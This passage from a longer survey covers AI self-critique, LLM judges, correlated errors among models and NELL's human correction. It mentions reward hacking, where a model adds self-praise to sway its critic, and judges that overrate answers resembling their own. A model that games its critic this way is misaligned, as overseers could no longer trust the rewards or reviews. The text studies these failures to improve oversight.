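A later pipeline ties the critic to tasks with checkable answers. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a model with about a trillion parameters. For mathematics and programming, the reward comes from known answers and tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model acts as its own critic.

The developers first taught the model to judge responses, using collections of preferences between them. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several responses to a request, then acted as a critic and compared them in pairs against written criteria, called rubrics. It also attempted tasks with checkable answers, and the developers used the results to keep updating the critic. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model had no such outside correction after its initial training.

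Some rubrics describe good responses in general, and others, written by people, cover particular kinds of instruction. To prevent reward hacking, two more rubrics say that a response must not open by praising the user or the question, and must not explain why it is a good response. Without the second rule, a model could raise its reward by adding self-praise that sways the critic.

The technical report credits this method with broad improvements, including in creative writing. But its benchmark scores are for the finished model, so they don't show how much the critic contributed, or how much practice on checkable tasks improved the critic's judgement of tasks that can't be checked.

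### When a critique raises accuracy

Researchers often say that a model can improve itself only if it judges answers better than it produces them. A simple calculation shows when this rule is exactly right. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gets 70 right. Its critic flags 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The model rewrites every flagged answer, and half of the rewrites turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one.

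The critic flags 18 of the 30 wrong answers, and rewriting corrects nine of them. It also flags seven of the 70 right answers, and rewriting makes 3.5 of those wrong on average. Accuracy therefore rises from 70% to 75.5%. Each row of the table changes one number, and the last column shows what happens if the program discards flagged answers instead of rewriting them.

| Right at first | Misses | False alarms | Critic's judgements that are right | Right after revision | Right after filtering |
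|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 10% | 81% | 75.5% | 84% |
| 70% | 40% | 30% | 67% | 68.5% | 80% |
| 90% | 40% | 10% | 87% | 88.5% | 95% |

Revision helps only in the first row, which is also the only row where the critic is right more often than the writer. To see why, let p be the share of answers that are right, d the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, and a the share of right answers that it flags. If rewriting fixes and spoils flagged answers at the same rate, revision raises accuracy when

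(1 − p)d > pa.

Suppose a model's answers are right with frequency p, and its critic flags a fraction a of the right answers and a fraction d of the wrong ones. The critic's judgements are then right with frequency p(1 − a) + (1 − p)d, which is greater than p if the critic flags more wrong answers than right ones, or (1 − p)d > pa. If rewriting is more likely to fix a flagged wrong answer than to spoil a flagged right one, a weaker critic can still improve the model's accuracy.

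The third row shows that a critic can help one writer and harm a better one, because a better writer has more right answers that mistaken criticism can ruin. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, most of the first answers were harmful, so there were few good answers to ruin. This may be why inaccurate critiques did so little harm.

Filtering raises the share of right answers whenever the critic is more likely to flag a wrong answer than a right one, even in the two rows where revision fails.

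### The generation–verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, used filtering to measure how much a critic adds. They define the generation–verification gap between a writer f and a critic g as

gap(f, g) = J(f, weighted by g) − J(f),

where J is the average score of the answers. The weighting can be a strict filter, as in the table, or it can favour some answers gradually. In the first row the gap is 84 − 70 = 14 points. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Since a strong writer has little room to improve, Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the distance to a perfect score, which gives 14/30, or about 47%.

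In one study, models from several families wrote 128 answers to each question and then judged them. On mathematics, the smallest models gained almost nothing from their own judgements, and some lost accuracy. When the models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute.

On trivia questions, filtering their own answers improved accuracy by less than one percentage point for every model tested, because a model that has never learned a fact usually can't recognise it either. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 answered 41.5% correctly, and filtering raised this by at most 0.3 points.

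Only the largest models improved on small Sudoku puzzles, though the researchers had expected better results because these puzzles are much easier to check than to solve. Filtering raised the share of right answers from 8.8% to 25.8% for the 72-billion-parameter model but made no difference for one with 7 billion. So a model may be unable to check a task even when it is easy to check in principle.

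Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero in models of every size tested after two or three rounds of training on filtered answers. A large batch of answers also became less likely to contain a correct one, so the models had lost some rare but correct answers. In the two smaller models, accuracy rose by more than the gap in the first round, but Song and colleagues traced the extra gain to more answers following the required format.

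### The early evidence against self-correction

Some early studies reported large gains from asking a model to review its work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that several of these studies had used the known answers to decide when to stop revising. Right answers were therefore never revised, as if the model's critic never mistook a right answer for a wrong one. The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA).

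| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two | Stopping when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Without the known answers, every model got worse. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer to a mathematics problem, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The size of some drops in accuracy is uncertain because the researchers tested the other models on only 200 questions per set.

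Unclear initial instructions explained another apparent success of self-correction. In a task that involved writing a text that included a long list of concepts, self-correction had raised one model's score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement more clearly at the start, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, examined how a model's assessment of its own work changes during revision. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the score a model gives its answer and the answer's true score. Six models translated sentences, assessed the translations and revised them for up to ten rounds, keeping a revision only if they gave it a higher score.

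In one case, the correct translation was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 instead wrote about "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two revisions, it had changed little except the phrasing, so the meaning was still backwards. On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect, a human rater gave both the first and last versions −11, while GPT-4 gave the first −11 and the last 0.

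The rater also scored 50 translations from each of three models before and after ten rounds of revision. No model's translations had measurably improved, but GPT-4's self-bias had grown from 8.1 to 14.6 points, and Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6. Accepting only higher-scoring revisions probably contributed, because a critic that makes random errors will sometimes overrate a revision, and those errors accumulate. Xu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

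### What later training changed

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reported that models could correct themselves if the instructions were neutral and the temperature was zero. These conditions don't seem to be enough, even together, since Huang and colleagues had used both with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy still fell. With the best wording they tried, though, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a percentage point, or one question in 200.

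A larger change came from training models to reason at length and to revise as they go. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how much this matters by placing the same error either in the model's own response or in the user's message. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after the model's error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own response has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some recovered slightly more often from errors in their own responses than from those in the user's message.

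Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models could often correct the mistake but did not do so without the prompt. Tsui attributes this to training on polished answers. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets he examined, the typical example contained no phrases like "wait" or "hold on", while the typical reasoning example contained dozens. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

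The blind spot was only partial. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) also found that models without reasoning training could recover from errors inserted into their reasoning.

These results overturn the broad claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning. But the planted errors make the problem look easier to fix than it is. When Tsui presented models' own errors to them as the user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The improvement also didn't come from self-critique alone, since much of the reasoning data came from models that were rewarded for matching known answers.

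### The same answer from the model or from a user

In a June 2026 study, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed that models are more confident in their own answers and measured the effect on several tasks. They placed an answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked for the model's confidence in three ways: the probability it gives to the answer being true, a percentage, and a phrase such as "somewhat high". The table shows, in that order, how many points higher each measure was when the answer appeared as the model's own. The first four rows are averages over six open models.

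| Task | Extra confidence | Extra calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8, 18.1, 26.8 | 9.8, 17.9, 26.1 |
| MMLU, no options shown | 7.5, 16.5, 19.6 | 6.3, 14.8, 18.1 |
| GSM8K, mathematics | 19.5, 10.1, 13.5 | 14.2, 8.0, 13.9 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 9.4, 8.0, 10.9 | 7.1, 6.3, 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 on MMLU, multiple choice | 7.6, 11.2, 22.2 | 7.7, 8.7, 11.3 |

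On the multiple-choice test, the researchers put every option in the model's turn, including options it would not have chosen. The extra confidence therefore came from where the answer appeared, whether or not it was right. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the total averaged 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Presenting an answer as the user's reduces overconfidence but does not remove it.

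When a model overrates its own answers, the harm depends on what it has to decide. If it compares two of its own answers, as in Constitutional AI and Kimi K2, overrating both equally doesn't change which one it picks. The bias does more damage when the model has to decide whether its answer is good enough to keep, or whether someone else's is better.

### Errors that writer and critic share

A model that criticises its own answer still lacks whatever knowledge it lacked when writing it, even if the answer is presented as someone else's. Suppose a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty. It writes that date, then approves it on review because it relies on the same knowledge. If one attempt happens to contain the right date, the model may flag it as a mistake and may replace it with the wrong one. Training on the revisions then makes the error more common.

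Self-critique works best on slips, which a model makes in some attempts but not others. As training removes the slips, the critic also makes a growing share of the errors that remain. This would explain why the gap that Song and colleagues measured disappeared after a few rounds even though the models still made mistakes. The researchers suggest a similar cause, that the models settle on wrong answers to some questions.

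An outside test can expose a factual error. A reference book gives a treaty's date, and running a program shows whether it works. Errors in a model's stated values are harder to find, because a test for them must first assume what counts as a good answer.

Kimi K2's rubrics, for example, penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward clear, single answers. The technical report warns that the model may overstate its certainty as a result. A critic using these rubrics would count the loss of justified caution as an improvement. A factual test could show that the confident answers were often wrong, but not how much caution they should have expressed.

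People can judge values, but their verdicts also depend on the standard they use. In earlier work at Anthropic, crowdworkers rewarded evasive refusals because they were harmless. For Constitutional AI, the researchers told them to prefer the answer that engaged with the request when two answers were equally harmless. The measured harmlessness gap between two older kinds of model then became much smaller, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the new instructions.

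### Bringing in something the model did not supply

Written principles let people see the standard a model uses to judge its answers, and object to it. When models trained with Constitutional AI overreacted, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage this, and behaviour seemed to improve. But the model may not interpret a principle as its writers intended, so people still have to read the answers.

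The protection is weaker if the model also writes the criteria for judging its answers. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), a model writes criteria for a task and then an answer that should meet them. Training rewards the answer for meeting these criteria and, separately, for meeting criteria from an outside collection. Because the model could raise the first reward by writing a few trivial criteria, the method adds a reward for format.

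Tools can make some decisions instead of the critic. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check every criterion they can, such as whether the response gives the right option letter, and a language model only for the rest. *SkillCoach* (2026), a system that revises its own rubrics for judging AI agents, does not let its judges overrule test results. It also rejects a new rubric if the only improvement is that the judge has become more confident, which removes one source of confidence inflation.

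A separate critic helps with errors it does not share with the writer. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap grew with the size of the critic and shrank as the writer became more capable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger judges led to better-trained models, even when the judge was bigger than the model being trained. However, a judge's accuracy on a test set did not by itself predict how useful it would be, and some partly trained judges worked better than fully trained ones.

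The easiest remedy is to open a new session and show the same model only the finished work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors in total.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
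| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, two reviews | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session worked clearly better than reviewing a second time in the same session, though the two sets of reviews also differed in language. It worked only slightly better than a single review in the same session, and that difference could be due to chance. An earlier version of the study reported a significant advantage over the single review, but that result came from the first of three runs, and Song later excluded one of the comparison runs because its records could not be verified. The same model did the reviewing in every condition, and it always missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

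## When independent checks catch errors, and when they agree on a mistake

Opening a new session lets a model reread its work without its earlier reasoning, but it still has the same gaps in its knowledge. A second check catches more errors when it fails in different places from the first. NELL's developers tried to build such checks into training through coupling, which meant training many learners together and requiring their outputs to be consistent with one another.

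### Three ways to couple learners

Suppose a program that collects names of countries has learned the pattern "flights to X". That pattern also matches cities, so the program starts adding Paris and Chicago to its list. If it learns only about countries, nothing in its data shows that they aren't countries.

Mutual exclusion supplies the missing counterexamples. If the program learns about cities at the same time, and its developers have told it that no city is a country, then every city it accepts becomes a negative example for countries. Paris is then evidence against using "flights to X" to identify countries. The rule can be wrong, however, because Singapore is both a city and a country.

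Type checking requires the items in a relation to belong to the right categories. The relation "is the capital of" needs a city and a country, so the program rejects "Brussels, Europe" unless it has already accepted Europe as a country.

The third coupling is agreement between views. Two learners examine different features of the same name, for instance its spelling and the sentences around it, and should reach the same verdict. If v₁(z) and v₂(z) are the two sets of features for a name z, the constraint is

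f₁(v₁(z)) = f₂(v₂(z)) for every z.

Nobody has to label z for this to be useful. If the learners disagree about a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong.

Carlson and colleagues measured the effect of coupling in *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning for Information Extraction*, from the same year as their 67-day study. They ran a pattern learner for ten iterations without coupling and then with it. In a third version, the pattern learner and a list reader had to agree before the program promoted anything. The figures in the last two columns of the table are products of averages, so they are only rough.

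| Version | Average precision for categories | Promoted per category | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 41% | 960 | 394 | 566 |
| Coupled | 78% | 360 | 281 | 79 |
| Two extractors must agree | 90% | 199 | 179 | 20 |

Coupling removed about 86% of the wrong entries and 29% of the right ones, which is a very good tradeoff. Requiring agreement was a worse tradeoff, removing another 59 wrong entries per category but also 102 right ones. That may still be worthwhile in a loop, where a wrong entry can produce more wrong entries, but someone who only wanted a long list would probably stop at coupling.

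The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of coupling, because the lists differ in length and the early entries in a bootstrapped list are usually the most accurate. The first 360 entries of the uncoupled list may have been more than 41% correct. The comparison also covers only ten iterations. NELL used all three kinds of coupling for 66 iterations, though it did not always require agreement, and the precision of its new beliefs still fell to 57%.

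### Consistency and correctness

All these constraints test whether a program's beliefs are consistent, but consistent beliefs can still be wrong, as Mitchell noted in his slides. For example, two of NELL's modules made the same mistake, classifying "persistent cookies" as baked goods. NELL's developers left open the question of when a learner that becomes more consistent also becomes more correct.

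A contradiction does not show which belief to change. If the spelling learner accepts a name as a city and the context learner rejects it, training them to agree will remove the conflict whichever one changes its answer. If the learner that was right changes, the program becomes more consistent but less accurate. Their agreement is also weaker evidence afterwards that they are right, since training produced it.

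Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much of the error that models share can be detected from contradictions. They had two language models judge pairs of claims in which exactly one claim is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both models do this on the same pair, they share an error, and researchers can count these cases without knowing which claim is true. The count gives a guaranteed minimum for how often both models accept a false claim.

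A model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the researchers call a flip. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those ten they both accept the true claim as well. The contradictions reveal these six shared errors. If the other four are shared flips, checking for contradictions can't distinguish them from correct verdicts.

No amount of unlabelled data is enough to work out the rate of shared flips without an assumption about which claims are true or how the errors are related. If the other claim in a pair were the true one and the models' answers stayed the same, a shared flip would become a shared correct answer, but an observer without labels would see no difference.

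Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what both models in a typical pair accepted was false.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge the same claims. Contradictions revealed as little as 5% of the shared errors on one dataset when the probes were trained on both claims of each pair, while the lowest figure was 20% when they were trained on only one. Training for consistency can therefore hide errors from a consistency check, which is a problem for any system that trains and audits its learners with the same constraints.

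### Working out accuracy from agreement

People usually add the assumption that the classifiers make their mistakes independently. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) showed that, under this assumption, the accuracy of several classifiers can be estimated from how often they agree.

Take two classifiers that answer yes or no, with error rates e₁ and e₂, and let e₁₂ be the chance that both are wrong. They agree when both are wrong or both are right. The chance that both are right is 1 − e₁ − e₂ + e₁₂, so their rate of agreement is

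a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

Anyone can measure a₁₂ without labels, but not the quantities on the right. If the errors are independent, e₁₂ = e₁e₂, and the equation rearranges to

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Each bracket is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin toss. Two classifiers give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. A third classifier brings the total to three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first classifier is

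(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the true error rates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the brackets are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first and second classifiers agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. From these three percentages alone, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which gives the correct error rate of 0.1 for the first classifier. The method must also assume that the classifiers do better than chance, because they would agree just as often if all three reversed every answer.

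Problems arise when two of the classifiers make the same mistakes. The next table varies only the correlation between the first two classifiers' errors. All three classifiers have an error rate of 30%, and the third one's errors are independent of the others'.

| Correlation of the first two's errors | How often they agree | Estimated error of the first two | Estimated error of the third |
|---|---|---|---|
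| 0 | 58% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 18% | 38% |
| 1 (identical copies) | 100% | 0% | 42% |

When two of the three classifiers are identical copies, the method rates them as perfect and the independent one as barely better than chance, although all three are equally accurate. A program that weighted its votes by these estimates would ignore the only classifier that could expose the copies' mistakes. Even when the correlation between two classifiers is only 0.3, the method greatly overestimates their accuracy.

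### How the method did on NELL

Real classifiers seldom make independent errors, so Platanios and colleagues relaxed the assumption of independence. With four classifiers there are 15 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and one for each group that might fail together, but only 11 agreement equations. Many sets of error rates therefore fit the equations, and their method chooses the set whose joint error rates are closest to what they would be if the errors were independent.

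They tested it on 15 NELL categories with four classifiers, which respectively used a name's spelling, nearby adjectives, nearby verbs, and the surrounding words in general. They checked the estimates against about 20,000 labelled names per category.

With three of the classifiers and strict independence, the average estimate was off by 2.8 percentage points, and some estimates fell outside the possible range. With all four and the relaxed assumption, the average estimate was off by 0.5 points, and the method ranked the four classifiers correctly in every category. With only 50 names per category, it was off by 0.8 points. Some of the improvement may come from the fourth classifier, which relied on spelling, quite different evidence from what the others used.

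The strict version did badly because the classifiers' errors were far from independent, even though NELL's developers had worked hard to separate the views. On average, the rate at which two classifiers were both wrong differed from the rate expected under independence by about eight times the expected rate. For example, if two classifiers are each wrong on 5% of names and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on 0.25% of names. An increase of eight times that amount would raise the rate to about 2.3%.

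The method was less accurate on a harder task, guessing from brain scans which of two passages of a novel someone was reading. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 points with four. Two later papers, also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, extended the idea. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) used a Bayesian model and again came within a few points of the true accuracy on two datasets. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical constraints such as mutual exclusion, so that impossible combinations of answers also count as evidence of error.

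Relaxing the independence assumption does not solve the problem in the example with two copies. A solution in which both copies are perfect and the third classifier is wrong 42% of the time fits every agreement equation without any dependence, so the relaxed method selects it. The method can handle moderate dependence among several classifiers, but it cannot detect shared errors that produce the same agreement rates as accurate, independent classifiers would.

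### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Today the second checker is often a language model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how different such models are. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Counting only errors matters because two good models will often agree by being right.

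On the first leaderboard, the models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would share many mistakes.

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors than other pairs did. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though the models had no publicly stated connection.

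Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, while two that are right half the time will match on only 50%. Raw agreement therefore makes good models look more alike than they are. The researchers' measure is

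(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

which is 0 for models that agree no more than their accuracy implies and 1 for complete agreement. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that the models give to every option.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. Errors in the answer key could explain some of it, because where the key is wrong, the best models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked as making the same mistake. Both studies also predate the current generation of models, so they are stronger evidence for the direction of the trend than for how similar models' mistakes are today.

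Choosing a checker from another family seems to help less than one might hope. For two models that wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with a correlation of ρ between their errors, Gorbett and colleagues give the rate at which both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

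With one kind of probe, the shared error rate was 9.8% within model families and 8.9% across them. With another kind, it rose slightly, from 8.4% within families to 8.9% across them. A more accurate checker may therefore be a better choice than one from a different family, although the results from Kim and Goel suggest that more accurate models tend to make more correlated errors.

### What a unanimous panel is worth

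A larger panel might still average out mistakes that two models share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 items, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the right answer.

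Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with this average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

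The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% as a panel. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on only about 0.02%.

Kohli also tried to improve the panel. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered accuracy to 69.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, scored 70.7%, below a simple majority vote. We would expect this kind of failure from the example of the two copies. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy added 0.2 points.

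The right answers in this test are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Some of the panel's "errors" may be reasonable readings shared by a minority of the 100 people. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only about 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 2.0 on a different test with fixed answers.

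Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models answer the same four questions. In one case, all three fail on the first question, and each model fails alone on one of the other three. In another case, no model fails on the first question, and a different pair fails on each of the other three. In both cases, every model is wrong on two questions and every pair fails together on exactly one. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

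Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but Chen found a similar excess on programming tasks, where all the language models failed on 7.9%.

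Voting, or any other way of choosing among the models' answers, could have solved at most 94.8% of those mathematics problems. This figure limits how many problems a panel can get right, but it doesn't measure how often the panel misleads. The 67 models may have given many different wrong answers to the same problem, in which case their disagreement would have served as a warning that was absent from Kohli's unanimous errors.

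Repeated samples from one model are an even weaker check. In a study with 53 computer science students, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 50 answers per question from 2025's GPT-4.1 models. On a hard multiple-choice science test, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. When it reasoned first, its error rate at the same level of agreement fell to 28%, so agreement is better evidence in some settings than in others. Claude models also made some of the same high-agreement errors, more often than chance would explain.

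### When the judge resembles the model

Shared mistakes are especially harmful when one model judges another's answers for training. A judge that compares answers with its own will mark a wrong answer right whenever it has made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models for this reason, especially those from the judge's own company. The judges also underrated stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were wrong.

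Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

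In a self-training loop, the answers that such a judge overrates enter the training data. The same thing happens with the synthetic-data filter that accepts one kind of error as readily as correct answers.

Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, this raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models improved most on tasks where the two models had initially disagreed most.

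Differences in accuracy explain part of that pattern, since the correlation fell from −0.85 to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for them. The researchers could not make two models less alike without also changing their abilities, so they did not show that the difference itself caused the gain. But the trained models correctly answered 42% of the questions that the smaller model got right and a larger model trained on the true labels got wrong. Those successes probably came from knowledge that the smaller model had and the larger one lacked.

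### Checks that fail for different reasons

A check is independent of a model if the two make mistakes for different reasons. The number of checkers and who made them matter much less. A language model from another company has probably learned from much of the same text, so it may have picked up the same errors, such as a wrong date for an event. Running a program is a more independent check on code, because whether the program crashes doesn't depend on what any model predicted.

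Even a check of this kind often depends on the model at some point, usually where the model decides what to check:

| Check | What settles the result | How a shared mistake can get back in |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | What the computer does | The model misread the task and wrote its own tests from the same misreading |
| Proof checker | The rules of the formal system | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
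| Measurement | The thing under test | The model chose the wrong quantity to measure |
| Separately sourced data | Records that other people made from their own observations | Both sources copied an older one |

Separately sourced data is the easiest of these checks to get wrong. Ten web pages that give the same date may all have copied it from one encyclopedia, which would make them a single source. A parish register or a laboratory's own readings would be better evidence, because any error in them would have a different cause.

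Mechanical checks also make mistakes. Chen graded answers by program, and an early version of the grader misread long-winded responses so badly that it got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. The fault was unrelated to what the models believed. Once Chen found it, he could correct the program and regrade every saved answer. A misconception shared by nine judges is much harder to correct.

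People can measure whether two checks are independent if they have some cases with known answers. Suppose a model and its checker are each wrong on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about two cases in 200. If a person labels 200 cases and finds that both were wrong on 12, the checker is missing more than half of the model's roughly 20 mistakes.

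## How much occasional human correction can do

NELL's developers hoped to keep the program on track with 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day, but they ended up giving it much more. Whether a given amount of help is enough depends on how fast errors multiply and which part of the system people correct.

### What people did for NELL

During the 67-day run, people's only role was to approve or reject the rules that NELL inferred from its beliefs, and they approved 92%. By iteration 120, NELL had learned 565 rules and people had kept 486 of them (86%), according to the October 2010 slides by Mitchell and colleagues.

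One rejected rule would have placed every basketball team in the NBA. NELL gave it a probability of 0.94 because 35 teams in its knowledge base fitted the rule and none contradicted it. That probability was high enough to promote a belief without support from a second module, so the rule could have assigned another 35 teams, whose league was unknown, to the NBA. No consistency check would have caught the error, because the knowledge base contained no counterexample, but anyone who had heard of college basketball could reject the rule in seconds.

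From iteration 100, in June 2010, the developers also cleaned the knowledge base every ten iterations. Carnegie Mellon University describes this as a few minutes of checking every two weeks. The slides list five minutes per predicate, so cleaning 182 predicates would take about 15 hours, or roughly an hour a day over two weeks.

In later years, much of the feedback came from visitors to NELL's website. Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2015 that people had marked 85,088 beliefs as wrong over the first 58 months, an average of 2.4 per predicate per month. The project's 2018 account gives the same total for the first 802 iterations. People rarely confirmed that a belief was right. The feedback was also uneven, with 31% arriving between iterations 100 and 166. That is about 390 items per iteration, compared with about 73 in the rest of the period.

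The table compares these totals with the size of the knowledge base.

| Knowledge base | Beliefs | Feedback so far | Beliefs per item of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | 440,000 | about 26,000 | 17 |
| November 2014, high confidence only | 2 million | 85,088 | 24 |
| November 2014, everything | 89 million | 85,088 | 1,050 |

The dates match only roughly, and the ratios do not give the share of beliefs that people checked, because many of the beliefs they marked were no longer in the knowledge base when its size was counted, and nobody recorded how many beliefs people looked at without marking. The 2018 account gives no feedback total through July 2017, when NELL had 117 million beliefs.

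Neither the 2015 nor the 2018 evaluation includes a copy of NELL that ran without human feedback, so the effect of the feedback is unknown. The best hint is that accuracy rose temporarily after the burst of feedback in 2010.

### When correction keeps up with error

A simple model shows what decides whether correction can keep up. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from NELL. Let E be the number of false beliefs at the start of a round. Each of them leads to r more on average, b false beliefs arrive for other reasons, and people then remove a share c of the total. The next round starts with

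E′ = (1 − c)[(1 + r)E + b].

Each round therefore multiplies the existing errors by (1 − c)(1 + r). The total stays bounded only if this factor is below 1, which means

c > r / (1 + r).

If each error leads to 0.05 new ones per round, people have to remove more than about 4.8% of all errors per round to keep the total from growing without limit. The table starts with 1,000 false beliefs and adds 100 per round from other causes.

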